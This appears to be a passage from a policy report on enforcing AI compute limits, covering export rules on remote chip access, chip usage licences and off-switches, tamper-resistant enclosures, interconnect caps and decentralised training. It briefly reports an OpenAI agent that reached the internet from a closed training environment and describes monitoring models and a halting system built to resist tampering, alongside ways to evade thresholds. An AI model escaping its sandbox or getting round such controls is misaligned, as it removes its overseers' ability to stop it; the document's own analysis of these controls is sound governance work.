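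The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese.

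The duty also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre later starts supplying such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such a company have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they face future export restrictions. Officials review applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 39 days. The rule would therefore do little to enforce the strictest proposed limit, although it was not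 designed to do so.

Splitting a run across providers may also weaken the rule. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers would seem to stay below the threshold at each one, and could use the chips together to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about 103 days. Joining the four sites for one run might make them linked, but the providers might not know about each other.

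The licence requirement applies when a company has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a restricted customer. In US export law, knowledge has long included awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, so a data centre cannot escape the rule by not asking. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. It also covers indirect access, so a data centre would have to ask whether a reseller stood between it and the real user.

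Company registers, contracts and sales records would presumably supply most of this evidence. Power readings would not help, because they would look the same for a Chinese customer and a Brazilian one. Data centres would need to know what a customer is computing mainly to apply the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Companies train these systems on AI chips too, so a classifier that only recognised training could not show whether the exemption applied.

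Like an export ban, the rule therefore depends mainly on who the customer is, but it also requires the data centre to monitor how much of its capacity goes to each customer.

By early December there was little evidence of the rule's effects. It was three weeks old, the deadline for existing suppliers was more than two months away, and companies could submit comments until 19 January 2027. Lawyers had begun advising clients on compliance. Morrison Foerster, for example, told operators with several sites to assess whether officials might count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. This advice does not establish that any Chinese developer had lost access.

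The rule covers exports and foreign data centres, but a Chinese company can still rent Nvidia chips in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both the current and previous administrations. US-based providers should be the easiest for the US government to inspect, so this gap reflects a policy choice more than a difficulty with monitoring.

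### How OpenAI stops its own jobs

AI developers have their own reasons to want a quick way to halt work on their chips. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be closed, and the company took two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks model workloads across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the process in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in training and, when they find a serious problem, send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a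 model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay, which arises because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions.

Jobs also stop when Control Room is down or someone has tampered with it, because the software rejects all requests that depend on it. Otherwise, an operator could escape a halt order by disabling the system that delivers it. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

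These figures suggest that speed need not be an obstacle to enforcing a training limit. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 35 seconds, or 0.14% of even a 10^24 FLOP limit, and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in two and a half hours, more than a third of that limit.

However, Control Room acts on requests for model output, and a training limit would also have to cover work that makes no such requests. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new attempts from the model, so halting those requests would soon leave a run with nothing to learn from. Training on stored text does not request output in this way, so stopping it would presumably take another control, such as ending the job on the cluster or switching off the machines. A cloud provider could do either without knowing anything about the customer's model.

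Control Room also does not replace outside verification, because OpenAI decides which behaviour justifies a halt, gives the order and measures the response. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether the list of jobs is complete, or whether the company would stop a profitable run if a regulator asked. A regulator could test part of this by choosing a job at random, ordering a halt and timing it, with a power meter to confirm that the chips had stopped, but the test would cover only jobs on the list.

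### Companies with their own chips and providers abroad

A know-your-customer scheme works best when the provider and the customer are different companies, but many of the most important developers, such as Google and Meta, run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies. They would apply the scheme's duties to internal use as well, so that a developer could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. Egan and Heim also allow for this, but say it needs more research.

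Extending the duties closes the legal gap but removes much of the scheme's value as evidence. A provider's bill is useful partly because two companies with different interests have agreed on it. When a developer meters its own chips, the record is just another of its own declarations, and a verifier would have to check it against power readings, inspections or the company's accounts. Close partnerships between developers and cloud companies create a milder version of this problem, because a provider that has invested in its customer also has an interest in finishing the run.

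Customers can also move to providers in countries with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. Until then, the United States has some influence abroad through its chips. The November rule applies to foreign data centres because they use American technology, and the bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. That influence does not extend to a provider in China that uses Huawei chips, and it shrinks as those chips improve.

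### Confidentiality and legal challenges

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy. Some sell confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep even the provider from reading a customer's data. Egan and Heim emphasise that a scheme based on identity and chip-hours is compatible with that promise, because the provider never opens the customer's files. A rule that depends on facts about the work itself, such as the training method or the starting weights, creates a conflict. To enforce such a rule, a provider could search its customers' data, which would drive many of them away, or rely on a proof from the hardware. Heim and colleagues think that confidential computing might eventually supply such proofs but needs further research.

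American courts would probably accept a duty to keep records more readily than a power to inspect them on demand. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping and reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a law that punished hotels for refusing to show police their guest registers, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand first. A compute scheme modelled on the banking rules would have a good precedent if it let a company contest an inspector's request before facing a penalty. However, a training run could finish before the review did.

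Another objection to the November rule is that it treats a change in a chip's use as a transfer that needs a licence. US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, but a data centre that rents out a chip may leave it in the same rack for years, so a company could argue that it has only sold a service. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". Congress could settle the question by giving the department explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the rental loophole, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

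Even a strong objection might fail in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the procedures through which companies usually challenge federal rules. A scheme for domestic customers would lack that exemption if it were based on ordinary regulatory law, so the US government may find it easier to impose these duties on a data centre in Malaysia than on one in Virginia.

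## Licences and off-switches built into chips

A cloud provider can halt a customer's work because it controls the machines. When a company owns its chips, or a foreign provider ignores the rules, no one can do this. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing a signed permission, called a usage licence. The restriction would apply wherever the chip went.

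### How a usage licence works

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed such a scheme in 2024 and called it offline licensing, because the chip needs no permanent connection to the authority. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide it into three parts: a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that counts the work done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how a firmware update could add all three to existing chips. One version works as follows:

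1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority with the chip's identity.
2. If the authority approves, it adds an amount of work and signs the message with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The owner loads the signed licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, and checks that the licence matches its own identity and the number it generated.
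4. The chip adds the granted amount to its allowance and begins to work.
5. The meter reduces the allowance as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows or stops until it receives another licence.

The random number keeps an owner from using the same licence twice, and the identity keeps one licence from unlocking a thousand chips.

Petrie's main design replaces the random number with a serial number on each licence. The chip records the highest serial number it has accepted and rejects any licence whose number is not higher. Owners could then load several licences in advance, but the chip needs memory that they cannot rewrite. Chips have some such memory in tiny single-use fuses, but Petrie expects only tens or hundreds to be unused. If each licence took one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average.

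The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy or clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days.

According to Ansari, the RAND scheme would let a chip without a licence continue at 1% of its normal performance, and Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. This would soften the effect of a late renewal, but 100,000 unlicensed H100s would still be as fast as 1,000 licensed ones, enough for a 10^24 FLOP run in a month. Under the strictest proposed limit, chips with expired licences in large data centres would have to stop completely.

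### Why the default has to be off

Chips could be left to run until they are sent an order to stop, but Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the order. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building without an internet connection. Smugglers could keep their chips in such a building. If a chip instead needs permission to continue, its owner gains nothing by blocking messages, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out.

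This default makes honest owners dependent on the authority. If the authority's servers or the connection to them failed for long enough, lawful data centres would stop too. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, backup keys in several places, and satellite links or couriers for emergencies. A thief who copied the key could license any number of chips, so Petrie suggests different keys for different batches.

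Ordinary power cuts would also cause problems. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance, so after an outage a data centre with 100,000 chips would need at least 100,000 valid licences to be fully working again.

### A cap on total work

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 FLOP. An H100 running at its full 10^15 FLOP/s uses it up in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, the licence lasts 29 days. A thousand such licences allow 10^24 FLOP in total, however they are divided among chips.

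An operator that has received only 900 licences cannot have performed 10^24 FLOP on those chips. Once it has received more than 1,000, the authority can no longer tell from the licences whether the operator has completed one prohibited run or a thousand permitted jobs of 10^21 FLOP, because the meters would count down in the same way in both cases.

The authority could remove the ambiguity by never granting an operator more than 10^24 FLOP in total. But an operator with 10,000 H100s would use up that amount in 28 hours at full speed, after which it could not even run inference. To let permitted work continue, the authority has to learn what the chips did under one licence before it grants the next. It would have to learn this from power readings, snapshots and checks on declared work. The operator would have a reason to cooperate, because if it refused the checks it would get no new licence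 and lose the use of its chips.

The length of the licence determines how much computation an operator can perform between checks. If each chip's licence allowed 10^21 FLOP, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP before any licence expired, ten times the strictest proposed limit. To keep the total between renewals below 10^24 FLOP, the licences would have to run out within 28 hours at full speed, or within three hours for an operator with 100,000 chips. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, licences for 100,000 chips could last 116 days. Usage licences therefore suit a high limit much better than a low one.

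These figures assume that owners use each licence promptly. An owner who saved licences could keep using the chip after the authority stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests requiring a signed report from the chip that it has used its earlier licences.

Licences based on clock cycles limit FLOP only indirectly. Because an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle as 16-bit ones, a licence meant to allow 10^21 operations in 16-bit format would allow 2 × 10^21 in 8-bit format. The authority would have to base the number of cycles on the fastest format that anyone might use.

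### Using existing counters and firmware

The fastest way to introduce licences is to reuse features that chips already have. Ansari lists counters on the H100 that measure FLOP, instructions, memory access, power and data sent to other chips. The H100 also runs only firmware signed by Nvidia and can reject older versions, which would stop an owner from reinstalling firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has all the essential security features, although it is unclear how much protected memory is free for recording used licences.

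Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and that a more robust version would take six months. Petrie thinks the change would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what it was computing. Nvidia could install the firmware on new chips at the factory. Owners of chips already sold would have to install it themselves, and a government could require this by law or make it a condition of easier access to future chips. But smugglers would have no reason to update chips that already work.

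Security is the main disadvantage. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for licensing against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. One flawed firmware release could also undermine the scheme on every chip not updated to a newer version. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the design, but thinks they would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

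Imperfect security may be enough for export controls. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) support firmware that disables chips if they are moved without authorisation or tampered with, or if their licence expires. They want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and do not expect perfect security.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design avoids depending on a single check by spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block generates its own random number, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as directing data left or right. When its allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that work and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits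 around them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks contain only the authority's public key, which cannot be used to create licences, so an attacker who read everything in a block would learn no secret.

Running so many blocks would be harder. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would need a billion new licences. Each random number is 128 bits long, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kB per renewal. Petrie's figure of about 10 kB per chip is enough for only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, the data centre would send out 32 GB a day of numbers that look the same as encrypted data. An operator that kept its machines offline to protect its models might reasonably fear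 that someone could use this channel to steal the models.

The blocks also share some weaknesses. A stolen signing key would unlock all the chips that use it, and a mistake in the common design would affect every block. Petrie therefore proposes combining several kinds of block, including some that do not depend on public-key cryptography. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. If 1% of chips had such changes, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip.

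Like the firmware, the blocks can only switch a chip on or off. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights or approved workloads, but does not work out how.

### A second processor that applies rules

The sealed enclosure and second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for compute accounting could also enforce rules. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, and the second processor a guarantee processor. This processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, so it can count operations and block the next step of a training run if that step would exceed a limit.

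This design could distinguish one run of 10^24 FLOP from a thousand jobs of 10^21, and could require a licence only for large runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest basic rules that would apply when a licence expired, so that owners could still use small clusters or run approved models. Those rules would have to be nearly perfect from the start, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction later.

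An owner could also bind its chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it could not withdraw early. Two rival companies or countries could then make matching commitments for, say, six months and renew them before they expired.

The count would miss some computation. Once a developer moves a model to ordinary chips, it can train the model further or combine it with others. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve the model more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend conservative limits on models that leave the system. On that estimate, a regulator that wanted to prevent the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP model would allow only models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP to leave. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and use them as one system, and each guarantee processor might treat the training runs as unrelated.

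In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) examine how to build the device. They suggest that developers might accept a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% to meet a regulation and 20% with strong support from leaders. Encryption alone could account for a noticeable part of that increase. They estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting everything between the chip and its memory about 11%. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

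To avoid waiting for new AI chips, Petrie and Aarne propose using the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster. These cards already encrypt data, and another manufacturer can supply a replacement. But a card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, and is easier to separate from the AI chip than a processor on the same piece of silicon.

| | Existing counters and firmware | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
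|---|---|---|---|
| What it can enforce | A cap on each chip's total use | The same cap, with stronger protection | Rules about particular work, including FLOP per model |
| Added hardware | None on suitable chips | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | A second processor and a sealed enclosure |
| Single points of failure | Signing keys, one firmware release | Signing keys, a flaw common to all blocks | Signing keys, the processor and its enclosure |
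| Readiness | Petrie estimated six months for a robust version | Circuit design for a future chip | Design, with a prototype that measures power |

Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. This division seems sensible, but it would leave rival governments waiting for the hardest of the three designs.

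### Attestation on current chips

All three designs need a way to show that a chip is genuine and running the right firmware. Attestation already does this for companies that rent computers and want to keep their data from the provider. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a process that relies on a key Nvidia builds into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, then signs a report on its state. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service combines this report with one from the server's main processor and compares both with a known good configuration. The customer releases the keys that decrypt its model only after this check.

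The work then runs in a trusted execution environment, and Nvidia calls the arrangement confidential computing. In principle, a verifier could use it to confirm which program an operator had loaded. Petrie and Aarne mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing signed records of how a model was trained.

The number of chips that such an environment can cover has grown quickly:

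| Nvidia generation | Chips protected together | Traffic between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, including the H100 | Several in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | 72 in one rack | Encrypted |

The Hopper entry comes from Nvidia's release notes of August 2025. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced confidential computing for a full rack at the start of 2026, with systems due from its partners in the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes encryption across the rack's fast links and attestation in the hardware. So Ansari's statement in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support several chips at once was already out of date.

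The protection slows the chips only slightly, at least for inference. When Nvidia ran a language model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell chips, confidential computing reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of requests. Nvidia did not report a result for training, in which chips exchange much more data.

A frontier training run needs many racks, and protecting each rack separately does not show that they all belong to the declared run. In a June talk on Nvidia's method for protecting several machines, two of the company's engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed unsolved problems, including how to treat dozens of processors and switches as one trusted system and how to stop one device from answering in place of another. A verifier would face the same problems with far more machines.

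Attestation also can't enforce a limit. Petrie and Aarne note that it can provide evidence that a particular program ran, but does not prevent the owner from running a different one without attestation. To enforce a limit, an authority would have to issue the next usage licence only if it received an acceptable report.

### Chips in the hands of a state

Most commercial chip security protects the user from thieves and hackers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that with a usage licence, the user may be the attacker. The user may also have the chip in its own building for years. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, commercial versions of these security features are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against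 sophisticated physical tampering.

CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In the first, owners spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid being caught. In the second, they spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught. In the third, they spend heavily and do not care about being caught. A cloud company in a country with working courts usually falls in the first setting. A government that has decided to leave an agreement falls in the third, so fines or loss of warranty will not stop it.

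A state can also study many chips before it attacks the ones it needs. It may already employ specialists in such work, secretly know of weaknesses in the cryptography, and have influence over a factory. If it extracts a chip's private key, it can forge that chip's reports.

Petrie aims mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, and treats stopping a state as a more ambitious goal. An attack that takes weeks of expert work per chip would be too slow to use on 10,000 chips, but a 10^24 FLOP run needs far fewer. The same protection could therefore be adequate for a limit of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 10^24.

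States may also distrust the chip's designer. An American government might trust a licence check designed by Nvidia, but a Chinese government would have to consider whether the circuit could also spy on its data centres. Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually provide the most detailed view of how chips are used, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting each side compare finished chips with it. Even then, a state that could make its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing some without the licence check.

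### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure around a chip shows inspectors that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responding enclosure detects tampering and erases the chip's keys, or permanently disables the chip by blowing fuses inside it. No known enclosure is certain to withstand an attack by a state, although people often call the tamper-responding kind "tamper-proof".

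Tamper evidence is easier to build than tamper-proofing. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and data centres usually have cameras. Some older seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI agreements because inspectors need to detect violations but do not need to make them physically impossible.

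That argument is convincing for meters and records, because an operator that wants to appear compliant has to keep its seals intact. It is much less convincing for an off-switch meant to stop a state that no longer cares about appearing compliant. Inspectors who visit every month might find 1,000 opened enclosures only after the chips inside had completed a 10^24 FLOP run. If the state expelled the inspectors first, nobody would check the seals.

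An enclosure that responds to tampering could disable the chip before the attacker gained control of it. Petrie and Aarne describe one with a mesh of conductors around the chip, sensors for heat, light and radiation, and a battery to keep them working when the power is off. Companies sell small security processors with this kind of protection. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the relevant US standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

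False alarms would also be more expensive with enclosures that respond to tampering. A faulty sensor could destroy an honest operator's chip, whereas a broken seal leads to an inspection. If one chip in a thousand were destroyed this way each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 annually, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices.

An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would contain more parts, so one would fail sooner, and opening the enclosure for repairs would defeat its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a rack can keep working after a few failures. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker who opens it many chips at once.

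CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding tamper evidence, and working towards full protection in later generations of chips. This order would provide some benefit early and give researchers time to attack each version before governments relied on it.

### How long it would take

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. According to Ansari, the same report estimated that it would take about another four years for enough protected chips to be in use. If the companies started in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

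Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range for guarantee processors built into AI chips. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a process started in December 2026 would end between August 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be faster but less secure.

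They had wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that data centres planned for the rest of the decade could include it. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and guarantee processors as needing research and development. The main advance of 2026 was the spread of confidential computing to whole racks. Nvidia developed this because customers want to protect their data and models.

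Chipmakers have less reason to build an off-switch. Petrie and CNAS both suggest rewarding those that do by letting them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The June text of the Chip Security Act creates no such incentive.

Even the longer estimates of the time until older chips are displaced may be too short for a strict limit. Petrie and Aarne count a chip as displaced once it is no longer useful for frontier models, but 32 working H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, however old they are. If the limit were that low, governments would also have to add protection to older chips, keep them under inspection or destroy them.

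## Limits on the connections between chips

Off-switches built into chips may not be ready until the 2030s, but an operator could rewire a data centre much sooner. Large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little data. A verifier could therefore permit inference and hinder training by limiting how much data may leave each group of chips, without reading the data.

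### The traffic of training and of text

In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and trains it on different examples. After every step, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated and average them, so that the copies stay identical. There is one change for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per value, each group has to send and receive:

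70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 GB

A single 400 Gbit/s link, a common speed in data centres, carries the 140 GB exchanged at each step in about three seconds. If a cap allowed only 1 GB/s to leave the group, the exchange would take 140 seconds. With ten seconds of computation per step, training would then take 15 times as long as with instant exchanges.

Copies of a model that only serve users have no data to exchange with one another. Scher and Thiergart use published figures for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, to estimate that a group of 128 H100s would take in at most about 85 KB of text a second. At that rate, 140 GB of text would last the group 19 days.

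The obstacle shrinks if the groups exchange changes less often. The table compares a cap of 1 GB/s with the cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) that Scher and Thiergart suggest. It assumes the chips wait during each exchange.

| Steps between exchanges | Training time under 1 GB/s | Training time under 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times as long | 112,000 times |
| 100 | 1.14 times | 1,100 times |
| 500 | 1.03 times | 225 times |

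A cap of 1 GB/s would barely slow a developer who exchanged updates every 100 steps. Compression weakens a cap further. If each exchange also required only a hundredth of the data, the 225 in the last row would fall to about three. These figures exclude any loss of model quality, which both techniques can cause.

### Fixed sets and narrow links

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed selling chips in a "fixed set", whose members communicate quickly with one another but slowly with anything else. According to O'Gara and colleagues, each chip would check for changes to its firmware or to the set's membership, and stop working if it found any. A verifier would then rely on reports from the chips instead of inspecting cables, but O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a whole set as an open problem. Repairs are another open problem, because chips in large clusters fail regularly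 and the owner has to be able to replace them without being able to add extra ones.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and an authority could raise or lower the cap. Aguirre mentions a stricter variant in which any two chips need an outside party's permission to communicate. One way to enforce such rules is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and issue keys only for approved groups of chips. Nvidia's newest chips already encrypt the traffic on their fast links, so part of the necessary hardware exists.

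In both designs, an attacker who compromised a few devices might be able to connect groups that should be separate, whereas getting around usage licences requires defeating the protection on every chip.

Scher and Thiergart's version works with existing chips because the limit is in the network equipment. Groups of 128 chips would keep their fast internal links, and a physical switch would limit each group's outside link to 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors would examine the cables and the position of the switch, and cameras would monitor both between visits. The verifier would also have to check the supply of approved cables, in case someone had altered them to carry more data, and might shield each group against hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. It would be easy to undo, since a government that left the agreement could put the old cables back.

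The cap is based on a calculation for Llama 3.1, in which exchanging all the model's changes at every step requires about 131 GB/s. The calculation assumes that exchanging less often and compressing the data could each reduce this a hundredfold, bringing it down to 13.1 MB/s in total. The cap is set about a hundred times lower than that, only slightly above the 85 KB/s needed for text.

Loading Llama 3.1 into a group of chips would take 75 days at the capped speed, so operators would need periods of fast access, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone could misuse these periods to exchange training updates. But at Llama's training pace, the exchanges would be about 28,000 steps apart, and the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite tested gaps of no more than 500 steps.

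The cap does not limit training inside a single group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven and a half months without any outside link. The same group would need six years to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 600 years to reach 10^27. Link limits therefore suit only the higher proposed thresholds, unless the groups are much smaller.

### A prototype with four chips

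In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher, tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Ordinary training of two small language models sent 2–3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged around 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, and video generation produced less traffic because each clip took longer to compute.

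Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Each exchange still caused a spike of 150–200 MB/s, which set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 MB/s. They conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would have kept the forbidden runs in their tests from finishing in a reasonable time.

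The prototype shows that the measurement is simple, and installing similar software would take a company an estimated couple of person-weeks. But a dishonest operator could falsify the readings, as with chip telemetry. The monitor covered only the main network connection and the links inside each server, and it took readings only once every 15 seconds. The experiment used four chips, which is too few to show much about large data centres, particularly since production systems spread a model over dozens of chips in ways that the experiment did not include.

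### Training over slow connections

Developers have commercial reasons to reduce the traffic between chips during training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that it is hard to get enough electricity in one place for the largest runs, and that OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. They call this distributed training, because one company coordinates it. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute chips with no central party in charge, so a regulator may have nobody it can order to stop.

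The published experiments have grown quickly in scale. The original DiLoCo experiment matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but its model had only 150 million weights. A later test with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. By the end of 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect had trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips on different continents that exchanged changes every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues report that such models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, although the organisers mainly wanted to show that the method was feasible.

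As of spring 2026, the largest training run over the internet was Covenant-72B. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it trained a model with 72.7 billion weights and compressed each exchange of data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the strictest proposed limit. In April 2026, researchers at Google described a version of DiLoCo that can mix different types of chip and continue when some of them fail. Closing one site would not stop a forbidden run that used such a method.

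### Rahman's estimate of hidden training

Rahman, who works at MIRI, asked whether a wealthy developer could exceed compute thresholds by using many small sites, each below the 16 H100-equivalents at which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring. Rahman assumed that the sites would have internet connections of 100 Mbit/s, thousands of times slower than links in a data centre, and that the developer would have up to two years to finish.

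Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much useful training such a network could do:

effective compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work that remains useful despite the slow connections. Exchanging data less often wastes 2–10% of the work, and compressing the data wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can waste up to 85%. The second factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small sites. They have to train a smaller model than would be ideal, so each operation improves it less.

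| Target, after the first loss | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Effective compute after both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

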